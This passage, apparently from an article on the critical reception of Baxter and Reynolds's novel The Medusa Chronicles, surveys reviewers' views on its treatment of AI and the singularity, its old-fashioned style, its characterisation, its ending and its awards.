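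A talking snowman also appears at the end, a reminder of the one that Falcon built as a boy at the toy Adam's suggestion.

By the end, the Machines have succeeded humans on Earth, and Falcon's transformation does not give the planet back. The two sides have not settled into coexistence, since humans survive in places the Machines drove them to and some still want revenge. Clarke expected Falcon to be an ambassador between two orders of creation. In The Medusa Chronicles, he becomes a new kind of mind, which opens a possibility beyond succession that neither the Machines nor Soames had considered.

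## How critics received the novel

Most reviewers liked *The Medusa Chronicles*, and even those with doubts tended to admire Baxter and Reynolds. Alexandra Pierce (2016), who reviewed it on her blog four days after its British publication, compared the news of their collaboration to Robert Plant jamming with Jim Morrison. She liked the book but did not love it. Her objections touch on most of the points other critics disagreed about.

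### The Machines and the singularity

Pierce enjoys stories about how artificial intelligence develops and how it affects humanity, but she thought this one didn't explore either subject far enough. The reviewer for the British magazine SFX was more impressed, and held that the novel challenges the assumption that a technological singularity must end in humanity's replacement. The singularity is the idea that machines more intelligent than humans will bring change too fast for humans to follow or control. The science fiction writer Vernor Vinge popularized the idea with a 1993 essay in which he expected superhuman intelligence within thirty years and the end of the human era soon afterwards.

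SFX's claim fits the novel's pace better than its outcome. The Machines do take the Earth, but more than six centuries after Adam's awakening, and humans still live on other worlds at the end. Falcon and Adam can still hold a conversation after seven hundred years. In many versions of the singularity, machines surpass human understanding within years or even days through the runaway self-improvement that I. J. Good described. Baxter and Reynolds leave this out, so an ambassador has time to be useful.

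The Barnes & Noble reviewer also denied that this was another story about the "rise of the machines", describing the Machines as "not so much evil as they are incredibly patient". That is a fair account of their temperament, although it comes from a company that sells the book, and the Machines are still conquerors. The reviewer for the site SF Book (2016) gave better reasons for thinking them unusual. This reviewer saw Adam switching between two older models, HAL and the robots Giskard and Daneel Olivaw in Isaac Asimov's novels, who protect and advise people. The Machines at first appear to share a single mind and purpose, but their situation turns out to be more complicated. Humanity, meanwhile, has fallen under a harsh dictatorship by the final crisis, which makes it hard for a reader to keep seeing the conflict as free people against tyrannical machines.

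Pierce also found humanity's distrust of machines hard to believe. She could understand suspicion, but "surely only after they've shown that they want to kill us". She acknowledged that the other books she had been reading might have influenced her reaction. This is the weaker of her two complaints about the subject, because people in the novel have lost an airship to a badly controlled robot before any Machine becomes conscious. Real people were also worried about AI in 2016, when public warnings were common enough for Reynolds to call them overblown.

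Her complaint that the novel underexplores AI is better founded. Readers see events mostly through Falcon, and the story skips about a century and a half between the strike at the ice mine and his return to Jupiter in 2284. In that gap the Machines grow from a grieving work crew into a power that can threaten the Earth. A novel about artificial minds would focus on how they came to their goals and whether they argued about them, but The Medusa Chronicles leaves much of that out.

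Kincaid (2016), a British critic, covered the novel in *Paul Kincaid's From the Other Side, May 2016*, a monthly column on new British books. In the same column he described a book with a similar starting point, Ken MacLeod's *The Corporation Wars: Dissidence*, in which a mining robot on a moon becomes sentient by a freak occurrence. He said he was more interested in MacLeod's book.

### An old-fashioned book

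Critics agreed on little about the novel, but several called it old-fashioned, or something close to it. Pierce meant this as a criticism. She disliked the distrust of machines and the amount of information that Baxter and Reynolds unload on the reader, though she said the latter bothers other people more than it does her. Maxim Jakubowski considered the old-fashioned quality a strength, citing the book's sense of wonder and its positive attitude to scientific progress. The blogger Terence Eden, in *Book Review*, called the novel "Proper, old-school, cracking sci-fi" and was amazed that Baxter and Reynolds could catch Clarke's voice while telling a thoroughly modern story. SF Book's reviewer similarly thought that some scenes in the outer solar system might have come from a 1970s magazine, but found the complicated consequences of Falcon's actions very modern.

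Kincaid thought the novel worked well as "good old-fashioned sf" and regarded Baxter and Reynolds as the living writers with the best claim to be Clarke's heirs. But he was not convinced that anyone needed another Clarke story when the two could have written something wholly their own. However, they began writing together because of the idea for this sequel, so without it they might never have written the original novel Kincaid would have preferred.

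SFX defended the decision to set the novel in an older vision of the future. Baxter's account in Lightspeed supports that defence, since he and Reynolds deliberately treated Clarke's 1971 future as an alternate history. He described Clarke's picture of a peaceful, unified world as a vision "that's been lost now" and said it was good to go back to it. On this view, the big talking machines and the missing internet are part of the setting rather than mistakes.

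The defence works for the technology, and perhaps for the World Government. It doesn't excuse the long explanations, because a writer in 2016 can set a story in an old-fashioned future without writing old-fashioned prose. Pierce seems to have felt the difference too. She counted the alternate history of NASA among the book's lovely moments, and enjoyed meeting real astronauts such as Frank Borman and Charlie Duke in slightly different careers. She also liked the whimsical idea that ballooning could inspire astronauts. But she found the characters' knowledge of old books odd. Falcon wonders whether anybody will recognise a reference to Tolkien, yet he can mention that Project Silenus takes its name from Euripides without having to explain who Euripides was.

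The balloons also appealed to Lunan, who reviewed the novel for the British magazine *Interzone* in 2016. He opened a revised version of the review, published seven years later, with the possibility of flying hydrogen-filled airships on Venus, Mars, Titan, Jupiter and Saturn. He recalled that the loss of the R101 in 1930 and the *Hindenburg* in 1937 had turned governments and the public against all airships.

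### Falcon and everyone else

Publishers Weekly (2016), the American trade magazine, praised the novel's plausible politics but thought its reach came "at the expense of some psychological depth". Pierce was harsher and felt that readers get to know Falcon almost by default, as the point-of-view character, while most of the others are nearly faceless. Her example was Hope Dhoni, who looks after Falcon for much of his very long life and so has more chance than almost anyone to become a full character. Di Filippo conceded that the characters are "not Flaubertian in depth" but found them solid enough to hold his sympathy.

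Other critics thought the characters were a strength. Niall Alexander, Reactor's reviewer, admired Falcon as an old-fashioned tragic hero who stands firm even when severely tested. SF Book's reviewer thought Falcon's guilt over his part in the crisis changed him through the centuries. The bookseller World of Books credits a blog called The YA Bookshelf with calling the novel "character driven". These critics disagree with Pierce less than their tone suggests, because Alexander and SF Book praised Falcon, whereas Pierce complained mainly about the people around him. A story that follows one immortal hero across eight centuries is bound to lose most of its supporting cast every few chapters, but Dhoni, who stays, is a revealing exception.

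Baxter attributes some of this to the two writers' different styles. He considers himself closer to Clarke, cooler and more cerebral, with characters who feel deeply but do not necessarily act on impulse. He gives Falcon's cool report on the loss of Earth as an example. He describes Reynolds as more visceral, a writer of physical confrontations with quivering lips and clenched fists, and thought these scenes much more vivid than his own. Some reviewers noticed the difference. Di Filippo either did not notice it or did not mind it, since he called the novel's voice "utterly organic and seamless" and heard Clarke in it without any pastiche.

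In the same interview Baxter said, "In SF the hero is really the idea." He added that the universe sometimes becomes a character, leaving no room for the deep characterisation of mainstream fiction. He was comparing himself with Terry Pratchett, his partner on the *Long Earth* novels, whom he admired for exploring people's motives in depth. He also said that science fiction needs characterisation and that critics underrate how good Clarke and Wells were at it.

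Baxter's example was Clarke's 1953 novel *Childhood's End*, in which humanity is about to evolve into a higher form. Clarke tells the story through a mother who is going to lose her son, and Baxter pointed out that parents lose their children anyway when the children grow up. *The Medusa Chronicles* has a similar pair in Falcon and Adam, and by Baxter's standard the novel depends on them more than on Dhoni or the politicians. Pierce's two main complaints are therefore hard to separate, because if Adam's inner life is underexplored, that weakens the novel's characterization as much as its ideas.

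The episodic structure made it harder to develop the characters. SF Book's reviewer thought the word "chronicles" in the title was justified because each crucial moment gets a small book of its own. Alexander thought the sections seem to stand alone at first but later inform one another. A reader who gave the novel three stars on Rambling Readers nearly gave up before the halfway mark, finding the first half "terribly disjointed", with abrupt leaps in time and little to connect them, and wondered whether linked short stories would have been better. The reader found it easier to care about the characters in the second half, which works more like an ordinary novel.

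### Comparisons with *2001* and *Childhood's End*

Nearly everyone who discussed the ending thought of *2001*, in which the astronaut David Bowman travels through an alien gateway near the end of his voyage and becomes a new kind of being. SF Book's reviewer compared Bowman's journey with Falcon's last descent into Jupiter beside Adam, and Alexander thought it fitting that the book ends in the same mood. Di Filippo described a "quasi-mystical cascade of epiphanies" that satisfyingly echoes *2001* and also recalls *Childhood's End*. *Childhood's End* fits the subject more closely, because in it Clarke had already written about humanity's own offspring superseding it. At the close of that novel, the children of Earth join a greater mind, their parents' species dies out, and the planet is destroyed. Di Filippo also named as a model Gregory Benford's *Galactic Center* series, in which humans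 struggle to survive in a galaxy that machines dominate.

SF Book's reviewer enjoyed the sense of wonder but raised the most serious objection to the ending. Inside Jupiter, Falcon and Adam discover a power greater than either side, which makes a truce possible. The reviewer wrote that this "feels convenient" and that the device, which Clarke also used, has less force in a more complicated political age. The reviewer also found Falcon's passage into a higher intelligence familiar from earlier fiction, but noted that Baxter and Reynolds leave some parts of the crisis unresolved and seem to understand the problem.

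The objection matters because much of the novel is argument. For centuries Falcon tries to persuade humans and Machines to tolerate each other. If they stop fighting because something stronger has appeared, neither side has accepted the other's case, and the truce may last only as long as the stronger party takes an interest. Readers who care mainly about Falcon and Adam will probably mind this less than those interested in the politics.

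### Ratings and awards

Publishers' pages are a poor guide to the novel's reception. Orion Books, the parent company of Gollancz, prints eleven favourable quotations without naming the critics. World of Books attributes some of them to *The Guardian*, *The Sun* and the blog For Winter's Nights. The only complaint among the eleven is that the book should have been longer. Orion quotes Alexander and Jakubowski accurately, so its selection misleads mainly by omitting critics such as Pierce and Kincaid. It also omits Alexander's one regret, that the book did not include "A Meeting with Medusa", as the German edition did a few months later.

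The independent reviews are still mostly good. Switzer gave the novel four and a half out of five in 2018, Eden called it "Outstanding", and the magazine *Good Reading* gave it three and a half out of five. Its average on Apple Books is 4.2, but from only 33 ratings, and people who buy a sequel to a Clarke novella are likely to be inclined to like it.

Locus (2017) listed the novel among the 23 science fiction titles on its recommended reading list for 2016. The magazine's editors and reviewers compile the list with other professionals, and both Di Filippo and Kincaid took part that year. The novel was then one of ten finalists for the Locus Award for best science fiction novel. Readers decide the award in an open online poll, as Locus explained when announcing the finalists. All ten finalists came from the recommended list, so the poll was probably not fully independent of it.

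*The Medusa Chronicles* placed seventh among the ten science fiction finalists in the Science Fiction Awards Database's *Locus Awards 2017*. *Death's End* by the Chinese writer Cixin Liu won. Reynolds won the young adult category that year with *Revenger*, which he wrote alone. *The Medusa Chronicles* was not among the six finalists for the Hugo Award for best novel listed in Eloti Designs' *Women swept nearly every category at the 2017 Hugo Awards* (2017). *Death's End* was the only Locus science fiction finalist on that list.
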